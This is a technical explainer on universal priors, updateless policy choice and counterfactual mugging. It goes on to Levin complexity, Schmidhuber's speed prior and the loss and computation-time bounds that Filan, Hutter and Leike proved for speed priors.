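# Speed priors and resource-bounded complexity as standpoints for choosing a policy once

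## What is a universal prior, and what does it mean to choose a policy from one?

A universal prior assigns a probability to everything a computer program could print. Researchers in algorithmic information theory use it to say how likely each possible course of events is before observing any of it. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known example in 1964. He treated the history of a world as a long string of bits printed by a program that was written by flipping coins. Coin flips are far more likely to produce any given short program than any given long one, so the prior favours worlds with short descriptions.

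To choose an action, an agent needs preferences as well as a prior, and a procedure for choosing based on both. It can observe what happens, update its probabilities, and pick the action that then looks best. Or it can choose a complete plan at the outset, covering every observation it might make, and follow that plan whatever it observes. The two procedures usually lead to the same behaviour, but where they differ, an agent with a fixed plan depends much more on its prior.

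### The Solomonoff prior

The construction starts from a universal machine, a fixed computer that can run every program. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses a machine that reads its program bit by bit from one tape and writes its output on another, and cannot erase what it has written. Some programs print a few bits and then stop printing. Others fall into a loop and print forever. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* compares these endless programs to physics, where the same laws act repeatedly on the present, producing an open-ended history.

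Now put fair coin flips on the input tape. A particular program p, with a length of |p| bits, comes up with probability 2^(-|p|). The Solomonoff prior M gives each string x the probability that the machine prints something beginning with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(-|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts a program only up to the bit at which x is complete, because otherwise it would count the same run of coin flips many times. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

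Prediction is then ordinary conditioning. After seeing x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) divided by M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end. Suppose, unrealistically, that only two programs print strings beginning with 000: a 10-bit program that prints another 0 next, and a 13-bit program that prints a 1. The 10-bit program has 8 times the weight of the 13-bit one, so M gives another 0 probability 8/9. If the next bit is 1 instead, the 10-bit program is ruled out and the 13-bit program alone determines later predictions.

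A second construction gives the same prior and makes room for chance. List every distribution that some program can approximate from below, give each one a weight that shrinks as its shortest description grows, and take the average. This form makes the central property of M easy to see. For every computable distribution P there is a constant c, greater than zero, such that

M(x) ≥ c · P(x) for every string x

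In technical terms, M dominates P. The constant is roughly 2^(-K(P)), where K(P) is the length in bits of the shortest description of P. For a distribution with a 100-bit description, the constant is extremely small, but it stays fixed as the string grows and evidence for P accumulates. Leike derives from this that if a program of |p| bits generates an infinite sequence, someone who always bets on the bit with the higher probability under M makes at most about 1.4 × |p| mistakes over the whole sequence, or about 1,400 for a 1,000-bit program.

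The guarantee depends on the choice of universal machine. Program lengths on any two universal machines differ by at most a constant, which depends on the pair and can be large. Leike points out that this rules out any guarantee about performance in finite time that holds for all machines. With enough data, M succeeds even on a terrible machine.

M is also not quite a probability distribution. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). If M(x) is 0.10, M(x0) is 0.06 and M(x1) is 0.02, the remaining 0.02 belongs to these programs. M is therefore called a semimeasure, meaning that the continuations of a string may together weigh less than the string itself. One can interpret the missing weight as the probability that the world ends at that point. Alternatively, one can rescale the continuations at every step so that their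 probabilities sum to 1, which Leike describes as Solomonoff normalisation. In the example, this keeps the 3 to 1 ratio and gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

No algorithm can compute M, but an algorithm can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight to a total whenever it prints x. The total never decreases, and it converges to M(x). But at any moment, many programs are still running without having printed x. One of them may be short, and so have a large weight, and it may print x after another billion steps or never. Because Turing's halting problem is undecidable, no general method can tell which. So nobody can put a margin of error on the running total or know when it is safe to stop.

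### Policies, updating and updateless choice

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive. To choose among policies, the agent needs a prior over worlds that respond to what it does. Leike's version of such a world takes the history so far and the agent's latest action, and returns probabilities for the next observation. With a prior P over worlds w, and a utility U(w, f) for how well things go in w when the agent follows policy f, the expected utility of a policy is

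EU(f) = the sum of P(w) · U(w, f) over all worlds w

An updating agent conditions its prior on what it has observed and then picks the best action, rather than using this formula directly. Updateless choice means finding the policy with the highest expected utility under the original prior and following it whatever the agent later observes. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), a LessWrong post, set out the idea, though the name "updateless decision theory" came later, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai's first algorithm worked out the best output for whatever input it had just received. In the version given in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at any input, keeps the best mapping, and looks up the answer when an input comes. Comparing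 whole mappings matters when actions taken after different observations have to be coordinated.

In a simple case both kinds of agent do the same thing. Suppose a prize worth 10 lies to the left in world A, which has prior probability 0.6, and to the right in world B, which has prior probability 0.4. Before choosing a direction, the agent sees a lamp. In world A the lamp is red 80% of the time and green 20% of the time, and in world B these percentages are reversed.

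An updating agent that sees red raises its probability for world A from 0.6 to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86, and goes left. If it sees green, the probability of world A falls to 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27, and it goes right. An updateless chooser compares four policies instead:

| On red | On green | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | 4.8 + 1.2 = 6 |
| left | right | 4.8 + 3.2 = 8 |
| right | left | 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 |
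| right | right | 0.8 + 3.2 = 4 |

The winner is the policy that the updating agent follows anyway. Each total in the table has one part that depends only on the action after red and another that depends only on the action after green, so the agent can maximise each part separately. The part for red is the updating agent's expected payoff after red, multiplied by 0.56, the probability of seeing red. Multiplying both actions' expected payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger. The argument works for any number of worlds and observations, as long as the payoff after an observation depends only on the world and the action taken after it.

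Dai makes the same point with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. An agent states the probability of red before each draw, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. Dai's agent picks the function from past draws to stated probabilities that scores best on average over all possible orders of the balls, and it never conditions on anything. That function gives the share of red balls among those left in the urn, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same numbers. So an updateless agent can learn from experience in the ordinary sense, because its policy can already contain the right response to each thing it might see.

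### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), another LessWrong post, describes a case where the two procedures lead to different choices. Omega, a being who predicts people's decisions and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks you for $100. On heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has come up tails. Omega explains all this and asks for the money, and you will never meet it again.

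An updating agent refuses. It knows that the coin came up tails, so paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. An updateless chooser compares policies from before the toss. A policy of refusing is worth $0, and a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (-$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

so it hands over the $100.

This case is harder than the lamp case because what the agent collects on heads depends on what it would do on tails. If the agent conditions on tails, it leaves the heads world, including the $10,000, out of its calculation.

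Dai writes the case as a short program (with heads and tails swapped) that calls the agent's decision procedure in one branch and Omega's prediction of that procedure in the other. An agent in Dai's scheme may ignore a world if nothing there depends on its present output, but it can't ignore the branch with the prize because Omega's prediction there depends on that output. The prediction needn't be perfect. If Omega is right with probability q whichever policy the agent has, paying has the higher expected value at these stakes once q exceeds 50.5%.

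Defenders and critics of the updateless answer agree about the coin and about Omega, but they disagree about the standpoint from which to judge the decision. Many people find the answer absurd because the coin has already landed, so paying now will not raise anyone's chance of getting $10,000. Several readers said so under Nesov's post. This is true, and a defender of paying can accept it.

The best argument for the earlier standpoint is that updating agents would want to take it themselves. Nesov notes that someone who heard about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they ever refused Omega, and an updating agent would gladly sign. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* criticizes causal decision theory, which judges actions by what they bring about, and evidential decision theory, which judges them by what they are evidence for, on the same grounds. Agents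 following either theory refuse when Omega asks, though they would see the value of agreeing beforehand. This is an inconsistency over time, and an agent that could rewrite itself would have a motive to remove it. I don't think it settles what someone who never signed anything should do once the coin has landed, and Nesov leaves that question to his readers.

### Why a fixed choice leans on the prior

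The mugging seems simple partly because everyone agrees that a fair coin has even odds. Suppose instead that the prior probability of heads is h. Paying is then worthwhile when $10,000 × h is more than $100 × (1 - h), which happens when h is above 1/101. The updateless chooser still uses h after seeing the coin land tails, and no later observation will change it, so whether it pays depends on whether its prior puts h above 1/101.

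One reader of Nesov's post tested this point by imagining an opposite predictor, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and asks them for nothing. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting this predictor and 1 - p to meeting Omega. At Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 - p), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is worth more only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless chooser still acts on its original p after it meets Omega, because revising p in light of that meeting would be updating.

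If an agent updates, evidence often corrects a bad prior. Suppose it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the true world, and each observation is twice as likely in the true world as in the rival. Ten observations are then enough to make the true world the more likely one. An updateless chooser gets the same benefit when payoffs separate by observation, as with the lamp and the urn. But when its action in one world affects what happens in another, the original weights determine how much good in one world it will give up for good in the other, however much it observes.

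Leike proves that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make even an updating agent misbehave drastically. The agent learns the consequences of the actions it takes, but generally not what would have happened if it had acted differently, so it may never get evidence against a false belief that some action is disastrous.

Nobody can compute M. A forecaster might start with a rough approximation and let the data correct it, but an agent choosing a whole policy needs the weights at the start, for worlds it may never observe. Dai's proposal assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities. Even for an agent that updates, the exact choices are harder to compute than the prior. Leike proves this for AIXI, the agent that updates a Solomonoff prior and maximises expected reward. No program converges on AIXI's exact choices however long it runs, although for any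 fixed margin, some program does converge on choices within that margin of the best.

Leike presents the speed prior, a variant of M that Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, as a computable alternative. It gives a program less weight the longer the program runs. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps might still print x later, but it would then add little weight, so one can stop waiting and know roughly how large the error is. Penalizing running time builds in an assumption that the history of the world takes little computation to produce. An updateless chooser that adopts such a prior will keep acting on that assumption even if it later observes a world that seems to require a lot of computation.

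## How do Levin complexity and the speed priors charge for computation time?

The Solomonoff prior M gives the same weight to a 50-bit program that prints at once and a 50-bit program that computes for a billion years before printing. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Correcting for this requires deciding how many bits of program length a given amount of computation is worth. The usual answer comes from a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973.

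### Universal search and Levin complexity

Suppose you want a program that prints the factors of a very large number. You can check any answer quickly by multiplying, but you don't know which program will find it or how long that will take. You can't try the candidates one after another, because an early one may never finish. Levin's universal search runs them all side by side and gives a program of |p| bits a fraction 2^(-|p|) of the computing time. (Levin credited Adleman with similar ideas, according to Schmidhuber.)

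A program p that needs t steps by itself finishes once the whole search has taken about 2^|p| × t steps. For a 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps, that is 2^30, or about a billion steps. An extra bit of length halves the program's share of the time, so the search takes twice as long to finish it. Doubling the program's own running time also doubles the search time, so it has the same effect as adding one bit of length.

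Taking the base-2 logarithm of 2^|p| × t turns the product into a sum, and Levin complexity is the smallest value of that sum:

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log t(p, x) over all programs p that print x

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x on the universal machine. The sum for a single program is its Kt-cost. Because running time enters the sum as a logarithm, even a very long run adds few bits. A run of 2^80 steps, more than a trillion trillion, adds 80 bits, the same as ten more characters of ordinary program text.

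Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program for x, regardless of running time, and no algorithm can compute it. Adding the time term makes the measure computable through Levin's search, as *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) points out. Any string x of n bits has a program that contains the string and copies it out. This program's length is n bits plus a constant and it takes on the order of n steps, so Kt(x) is at most about n + log n plus a constant. Any program with a lower Kt value must be shorter than this bound and finish within a known number of steps, so the search only has to run a finite number of programs and can stop each one at its step limit.

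### The FAST algorithm

Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), which contains an early version of the speed prior, looks for the most efficient way to compute every computable string at once. One obvious method lists all bit strings in order of length, but then a string of n ones turns up only after about 2^n other strings, though a tiny program could print it directly. Schmidhuber's algorithm, FAST, is Levin's search with the test for a correct answer removed. It works in phases and starts from scratch in each one. In phase i it takes every program p of at most i bits and runs it for 2^(i-|p|) steps:

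| Phase | 1-bit programs | 2-bit programs | 3-bit programs | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 programs, 1 step each | none | none | 2 |
| 2 | 2 programs, 2 steps each | 4 programs, 1 step each | none | 8 |
| 3 | 2 programs, 4 steps each | 4 programs, 2 steps each | 8 programs, 1 step each | 24 |

Each new phase doubles every program's allowance of steps and gives programs one bit longer their first step. In phase i, the programs of each length get 2^i steps in total, so the phase takes i × 2^i steps. Every phase starts the programs again from the beginning, but all the earlier phases together take less time than the current one.

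A program p prints x in phase i if t(p, x) is at most its allowance, 2^(i-|p|). Taking logarithms gives |p| + log t(p, x) ≤ i, where the left side is the program's Kt-cost. So p first prints x in the phase equal to its Kt-cost, rounded up to a whole number, and x first appears in phase Kt(x), also rounded up.

FAST therefore produces each string almost as quickly as the fastest program for that string would alone. Schmidhuber puts the slowdown at a constant factor that depends on the program's length but not the string's. The step counts in the table imply a further factor of roughly the number of phases, because they include a separate run for every prefix of a longer program.

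### From FAST to the speed priors

To turn FAST into a prior, Schmidhuber adds a postulate: the total prior probability of all strings that the most efficient method cannot compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. He motivates it with a thought experiment about observers who live in a world that FAST is computing. They can infer that whoever runs the algorithm had enough resources to produce them, but they don't know how much further the computation will go. Schmidhuber argues that they should consider a phase less likely the more it costs. Since each phase takes roughly twice the resources of the one before, he gives it half the probability, so phase i gets 2^(-i). Within a phase, programs have the same weights as under M. The result is Schmidhuber's speed prior:

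S_Fast(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^(-i) × (the sum of 2^(-|p|) over programs p that print x in phase i)

It is easier to see what this does to a single program. Suppose p first prints x in phase i, which adds 2^(-i) × 2^(-|p|) to the total. It prints x again in every later phase, with half the weight each time, so its contributions add up to 2 × 2^(-i) × 2^(-|p|). The phase number i is |p| + log t rounded up, which puts 2^(-i) somewhere between half of 2^(-|p|)/t and the whole of it. So p contributes between one and two times 2^(-2|p|)/t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove this as their Proposition 3:

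S_Fast(x) = the sum of 2^(-2|p|) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x, up to a constant factor

The 2 in the exponent means that S_Fast penalises length twice. A longer program first runs in a later phase, which has a lower probability, and it also has a lower weight within that phase.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, defines the same prior with a coin-tossing procedure called GUESS, which shows the double penalty in another way. The machine starts with a budget of one step and an empty program. Whenever the budget runs out, it tosses a coin, doubling the budget on heads and stopping on tails. Whenever it needs another bit of program, it tosses the coin to choose the bit and halves the budget. For a program p to run for t steps, the tosses have to produce all its bits, which has probability 2^(-|p|). They also have to produce enough doublings to undo |p| halvings and still leave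 t steps, which takes about |p| + log t heads and has probability 2^(-|p|)/t. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 2^(-2|p|)/t again.

Filan and his co-authors propose a variant that penalises length only once. They take the formula for M and replace each program's length with its Kt-cost:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(-|p|) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x

S_Kt can also be written in terms of phases (their Proposition 4). Up to a constant factor, S_Kt(x) is the sum over all phases i of 2^(-i) times the number of programs that print x in phase i. The derivation is the same as for S_Fast, except that each program p that finishes in a phase counts fully, whereas S_Fast multiplies its contribution by another 2^(-|p|).

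S_Kt can also be seen as M with a random time limit. Coin tosses produce a program, as for M, and the time limit is at least t with probability 1/t. S_Kt(x) is the probability that the program prints x within the limit. A program's weight under S_Kt is also the reciprocal of the time Levin's search needs to finish it, so in both the prior and the search, doubling a program's running time has the same effect as making it one bit longer.

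### Two properties of a speed prior

Filan and co-authors name two properties that justify calling S_Fast a speed prior, and they prove both for S_Kt. One, a version of Schmidhuber's postulate, is that the strings no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. For example, worlds that take more than a trillion steps to produce together have at most a trillionth of the prior weight.

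For the proof, a string is hard if no program prints it within t steps. Every hard string has a shortest hard beginning, whose weight includes the weights of all its continuations, so it is enough to bound the total weight of these shortest beginnings. None of them is the beginning of another, and the machine cannot erase what it has printed, so no program for one can be the beginning of a program for another. A sequence of coin flips can therefore start with at most one of these programs, which means that their weights under M, the 2^(-|p|) terms, sum to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality). Each program runs for more than t steps, so S_Kt divides its term by more than t, and the total is at most 1/t.

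The same reasoning bounds the error from stopping early. If every program runs for T steps, those that have not yet printed x can together add at most 1/T to S_Kt(x). T may need to be enormous, though, because S_Kt(x) may be tiny.

The other property is that in the long run only the fastest programs count. Suppose some program prints the first n bits of an infinite sequence within f(n) steps, and let g(n) be a running time that grows faster, so that f(n)/g(n) tends to zero. As n grows, programs that take at least g(n) steps to print those n bits contribute a vanishing share of the bits' total weight under S_Kt.

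The proof compares two bounds. By the Kraft inequality, the slow programs have a combined weight of at most 1/g(n). The fast programs include q, so their combined weight is at least 2^(-|q|)/f(n). The ratio of slow to fast is therefore at most

2^|q| × f(n) / g(n)

and this goes to zero because 2^|q| doesn't change as n grows. Schmidhuber had proved the corresponding theorem for S_Fast in the same way. However many slow programs print the same beginning, they can't make up for their lack of speed.

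"In the long run" can mean a very long time, though. If q has 100 bits and prints one bit per step, and the slow programs take n² steps, the bound on the ratio is 2^100/n, which falls below 1 only once the sequence has more than 2^100 bits. Before that, a short, slow program can outweigh every fast one.

### How heavy should the charge be?

Two programs can print the same history and then print different continuations. For example, program A might be 20 bits long and run for 2^40 steps (about a trillion), while program B is 35 bits long and runs for 2^10 steps (about a thousand).

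| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^(-20) | 2^(-35) | A ahead by a factor of 2^15 |
| S_Kt | 2^(-60) | 2^(-45) | B ahead by a factor of 2^15 |
| S_Fast | 2^(-80) | 2^(-80) | tie |

The factor 2^15 is about 33,000, so someone who uses M is almost certain that A's continuation will come true, and someone who uses S_Kt is just as confident about B's. FAST finishes B in phase 45 and A in phase 60, but S_Fast gives them equal weight because B's 15 extra bits exactly offset its 15-phase lead.

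S_Fast penalizes extra running time less steeply than S_Kt does, although its overall penalty is larger. Being one bit shorter makes up for running four times as long under S_Fast, but only twice as long under S_Kt.

These priors belong to a larger family, in which a program's weight is

2^(-|p|) / t^a

and the exponent a sets the rate of the time charge. With a = 0 there is no charge, and the prior is M. With a = 1 it is S_Kt. In bits, program A now costs 20 + 40a and program B costs 35 + 10a. A is ahead when a is below 1/2, B is ahead when a is above 1/2, and at a = 2 B leads by a factor of 2^45. The tie at 1/2 explains the tie under S_Fast, whose weights are the squares of the weights at a = 1/2. Squaring leaves the order of any two programs unchanged but makes the gaps between them larger.

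The proofs of the two properties also work for other rates. For any a above zero, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t^a, and programs whose running time grows more slowly eventually outweigh the others. These results therefore give no reason to prefer a = 1. Schmidhuber's postulate specifies that value, but it rests on a judgement about how quickly probability should fall as computation time rises. On the website Serious Science, he claims only that the speed prior is a "quite reasonable way of translating resource limitations into a priori probabilities".

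The rate a = 1 is also a borderline case for expected running time, which is finite if the chance of running for at least t steps falls as 1/t^a with a above 1. Schmidhuber notes that GUESS has an infinite expected running time. The chance of a budget of 2^i steps is about 2^(-i), so each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the expectation, and the number of doublings is unlimited. Long computations are improbable at this rate, but together they account for nearly all of the expected computation.

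At the other extreme, penalizing only time and not length does not give a prior, because the weights have no finite sum. The survey post *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* explains this for Turing machines. There are 2^n programs that each copy out a different string of n bits, and each takes on the order of n steps. If their weights depend only on time, they fall as a power of n while the number of programs doubles with each extra bit, so the total weight grows without limit.

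A time penalty can be too heavy even when combined with a length penalty. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a post about training AI systems, argues that a strong enough preference for speed just produces a lookup table, a program that stores all the answers and reads them off instead of working them out. Such a program may be very fast, but it captures no pattern in the data and can't handle cases it hasn't stored. The post concludes that the prior also needs a substantial preference for simplicity.

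Whether a time penalty is too heavy depends on its form. Suppose a 100-bit rule takes n³ steps to print n bits, while a table takes about n bits of program and n steps. With a = 1 and n = 1,000, the total is about 130 bits for the rule and 1,010 for the table. Raising a to 50 makes the table's total lower, at about 1,500 bits against 1,600 for the rule. But with the same a and n = 10,000, the rule's total is about 2,100 bits and the table's is about 10,700. The table's length grows in proportion to n, while the rule's time penalty grows only with log n. So for any fixed a, a rule with a polynomial running time has a lower total than the table once n is large enough.

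But at a = 1, the table already gets more prior weight than any rule that takes much more than 2^n steps to print n bits. If the penalty grows with the running time itself instead of its logarithm, the table gets more weight than even moderately slow rules. Eric Allender's complexity measure KT has a penalty of this kind. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) describes KT as adding a program's length directly to its running time, where the program produces any one bit of a string when given that bit's position. If each step added one bit to the penalty, the total for the 100-bit rule would be about a billion bits at n = 1,000, compared with about 2,000 for the table.

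The argument about lookup tables also depends on what counts as time. The machine behind S_Fast and S_Kt reads its program one bit at a time, so it takes at least a million steps to read a table a million bits long. A circuit's running time is instead its depth, the largest number of gates between an input and an output. Finding an entry in a table of N entries takes a depth of about log N, whereas checking whether a number is odd only requires looking at its last bit, however long the number is. A penalty on depth would favour this direct calculation over the table, no matter how heavy the penalty was. This holds only for functions that a circuit can compute in less depth than a table lookup, and most tasks of interest are probably harder than that. The case for direct calculation is stronger if one also counts the time signals take to travel, because some entries of an N-entry table in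 three-dimensional space must be at least about N^(1/3) away.

### A gradual charge or a fixed limit?

One could set a time limit instead of penalizing each doubling of computation time. Programs that finish within the limit would keep their full weight under M, and all others would have none. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines both Kt and a complexity measure that requires the program to finish within a prescribed time. A measure with fixed limits on time and memory is computable, but *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that it lacks the universal properties of the unlimited version.

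The result then depends on where the limit is. With a limit of 2^39 steps, program A has no weight and B's continuation is certain. With a limit of 2^40 steps, A just finishes and outweighs B by a factor of 2^15. Under the gradual charge, making A twice as fast or twice as slow changes its weight only by a factor of 2.

Vladimir Vovk developed a more flexible kind of limit in 1989, which Filan and co-authors compare with S_Kt. Vovk fixes two functions of n in advance. The first limits how many bits of a possibly endless program the machine may read to compute the probability of an n-bit string, and the second limits how many steps it may take. If the first grows logarithmically in n, the second grows polynomially, and both are quick to compute, a single predictor does well on every data source that stays within the limits.

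The limits grow with the data, but someone still has to choose them. If the step limit is n² and the true source takes n³ steps, Vovk's guarantee does not apply. S_Kt requires no such choice and covers every source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, whatever the polynomial. Filan and colleagues consider this S_Kt's main advantage over Vovk's method.

Schmidhuber objects to fixed time limits because nobody has given a good reason for choosing one over another. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* he calls the polynomial limits that theoretical computer scientists commonly study "somewhat arbitrary", and asks why one should stop there if running time matters at all. In *The New AI* he adds that no prior based on time-bounded complexity is universally accepted or has a convincing motivation outside specialised applications.

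A similar point applies to the gradual charge, because someone has to choose the exponent a, but a mistake there does less damage. If the true world's program takes n² steps to print n bits, raising a from 1 to 2 divides its weight by another n². For a million bits of data, this is a loss of about 40 bits, which an updating agent can recover from a modest amount of evidence. A limit that is too low gives the true world a weight of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

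An updateless chooser ignores whatever happens in worlds to which its prior assigns zero weight. Under a speed prior, every computable history keeps some weight at any finite length, so a world that takes a long time to compute can still affect the choice of policy if enough is at stake there. But the exponent a also sets the relative weight the chooser gives to good in A's world and good in B's, and moving a from 0 to 1 changes that ratio by a factor of 2^30.

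Fixed limits have one practical advantage. Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time, but Filan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time program can approximate either speed prior to within a fixed percentage for every string.

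## How well do speed priors predict, and how long do they take to compute?

Schmidhuber didn't work out how long S_Fast takes to compute, and the only bound on its errors at the time covered data drawn from a prior much like S_Fast itself. In 2016, Filan and colleagues bounded the computation time and errors of both S_Fast and S_Kt. Their error bounds assume a predictor that conditions the prior on the data so far. The bounds also apply to a policy chosen once if the predictions affect only the score, as with Dai's urn.

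### From domination to a bound on errors

Suppose a source μ, a probability distribution over sequences, produces bits one at a time. A predictor guesses each bit before it appears, then incurs a loss between 0 and 1. If the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the total loss is the number of errors. The benchmark is an informed predictor, which uses μ itself to make its guesses. Let L be its expected loss over the first n bits. When the loss counts errors, L is n/2 for a fair coin and 0 for a deterministic source.

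How much worse a predictor does with a prior S depends on a single number:

D = the expected value, under μ, of ln(μ(x) / S(x)), where x is the first n bits

The extra loss is then at most

2D + 2 · sqrt(L · D)

Marcus Hutter proved this for M, and the proof works for any prior. D compares the probabilities of whole strings, but it also limits errors on single bits. Both μ(x) and S(x) are products of the probabilities of successive bits, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per bit. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* shows that each term's expected value measures how far S's probabilities for the next bit are from the true ones. These expected values are never negative, so if D is small, S can't be badly wrong very often.

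Domination keeps D small. If S(x) is at least μ(x)/g(n) for every string x of n bits, then D is at most ln g(n). For M and any computable source, g is a constant, so D stays below a fixed limit however long the sequence gets. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound for the deterministic case. If the shortest program for an infinite sequence has K bits, then the amounts by which M's probability for the true next bit falls short of 1 add up to at most K × ln 2 over the whole sequence.

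### S_Kt on sources that are cheap to compute

For a speed prior, the factor g grows with n because the time penalty grows. Filan and co-authors prove that under S_Kt, g grows only polynomially if μ is "estimable in polynomial time". This means that some program can compute μ(x), up to a constant factor, in time polynomial in the length of x. D then grows no faster than log n.

Suppose D is 50 after a million bits. For a fair coin, L is 500,000, so the extra loss is at most 100 + 2 × sqrt(25,000,000) = 10,100, or about 1% of the predictions. For a deterministic source, L is zero, so the predictor makes at most 100 errors.

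Proving the bound requires, for each string x, a reasonably fast program that isn't much longer than -log μ(x) bits. Filan and colleagues build a machine that decodes such programs. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible outputs, giving each string a stretch as wide as its probability. If the first bit is 0 with probability 3/4, strings beginning with 0 get the stretch from 0 to 0.75. If the second bit has the same odds, strings beginning with 01 get the stretch from 0.5625 to 0.75. The machine reads its program as the binary digits of a point in the interval, and prints each bit once the digits read so far determine which stretch contains the point. The program 101 covers the points from 0.625 to 0.75, so the machine prints 01.

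Every stretch contains a binary interval at least a quarter as wide, so x has a program of at most about -log μ(x) + 2 bits. To print n bits, the machine calculates 2n probabilities, each in polynomial time, and reads its program. The universal machine can simulate this machine with a fixed number of extra bits and a polynomial slowdown. S_Kt(x) is therefore at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n and -log μ(x). The average of -log μ(x) is the entropy of the source, which is at most n bits, so D is at most the logarithm of a polynomial in n.

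### S_Fast and random data

The same argument fails for S_Fast because S_Fast penalises length twice. A program of -log μ(x) bits has weight 2^(-|p|) = μ(x) under M, but μ(x)² under S_Fast, before the penalty for running time. The bound on D becomes the earlier logarithmic term plus the entropy of the source. For n fair coin flips the entropy is n bits, so the bound on errors grows in proportion to n. This bound is useless because n predictions can contain at most n errors.

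A better estimate of S_Fast wouldn't help, because its domination factor does shrink exponentially. Most strings of n coin flips have no program much shorter than n bits, so S_Fast gives them weights of around 2^(-2n). But poor domination doesn't prove that the predictions are poor. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time. If S_Fast(x) were μ(x)², its odds on heads would be 16 to 1 (0.64 to 0.04), when the true odds are 4 to 1. A predictor with these odds would still guess heads every time, like one that knows the coin's bias, but it would be overconfident in heads and accept bets that it should refuse. This is only a rough picture, because actual weights also vary with running times and constant factors. Filan and colleagues suspect that the S_Kt bound is false for S_Fast on random data, but they leave the question open.

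The problem disappears when the source is deterministic, because μ(x) and its square are both 1 for the true string. If a program p prints the sequence in polynomial time, S_Fast gives the first n bits a weight of at least about 2^(-2|p|)/t. D is then at most about 2|p| + log t bits, which again grows like log n.

### The cost of computing the priors

Filan and colleagues approximate each prior to within any fixed percentage by running phases of FAST and adding up the contributions they find. They stop once the remaining contributions are guaranteed to be small compared with S(x).

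The phases after phase k add at most 2^(-k) to S_Fast(x). A program that copies out an n-bit string x has about n bits, so S_Fast(x) is never much below 2^(-2n), and about 2n phases are enough to approximate it. A 20-bit string takes 40 phases, or roughly 10^14 steps.

For S_Kt, the missing contributions shrink much more slowly because it penalises program length only once, which also makes it easier to analyse as a predictor. After k phases, the programs that need more than 2^k steps can add at most 2^(-k), as before. But there may also be 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits that run quickly and have yet to finish. Each contributes 2^(-(k+1)) divided by its running time, which is at least k + 1 steps because the program must be read, so together they could add up to 1/(k+1). Getting this below S_Kt(x), which may be around 2^(-n), takes about 2^n phases. For the same 20-bit string, that is about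 a million phases, and the last of them takes more than 2^1,000,000 steps.

Both priors are cheaper along a sequence that some program p prints in polynomial time, because S(x) then stays much larger:

| Prior | Worst case | Along a polynomial-time sequence |
|---|---|---|
| S_Fast | exponential in n | polynomial in n |
| S_Kt | doubly exponential in n | exponential in a polynomial of n |

Predicting the next bit also requires evaluating the wrong continuation. A fairly short program produces that continuation too, by running p for n bits and then printing the opposite of what p would print. Specifying n takes about 2 log n bits, which S_Fast penalises twice, so the weight falls by a factor of about n^4 and the total time remains polynomial.

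A polynomial number of steps can still be impractically large, though. The number of steps for S_Fast includes a factor of 2^(2|p|), which doesn't grow with n but is about 10^60 for a 100-bit program. The table's entries are also upper bounds, and Filan and colleagues don't know by how much a better algorithm could lower them, except that no polynomial-time algorithm works for every string.

### A sequence that defeats every fast approximation

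The proof is by contradiction. If a polynomial-time program could approximate S_Kt to within, say, 1%, we could use it to build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we would run the program to predict the more likely next bit, then write the other one. If both bits were equally likely, we would treat 0 as the prediction and write 1.

The construction runs the polynomial-time approximation only twice per bit, so the whole sequence takes polynomial time to compute. The sequence is also deterministic, so the loss bound for S_Kt applies. An approximation within 1% raises D by only about 0.01, so a predictor that uses it should make a number of errors that grows like log n. But the sequence is constructed so that the predictor gets all n bits wrong, so no polynomial-time program can approximate S_Kt this closely.

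The same proof works for S_Fast, because it only needs the bound for deterministic sequences. A similar argument shows that M can't be computable, because it predicts all computable sequences. Any method that learns every deterministic sequence in a class and can also be run within that class would have to learn the sequence built to defeat it, which is a contradiction. Vovk's predictor avoids this because it covers only sources within fixed limits, and the sequence that defeats it takes longer to compute than those limits allow.

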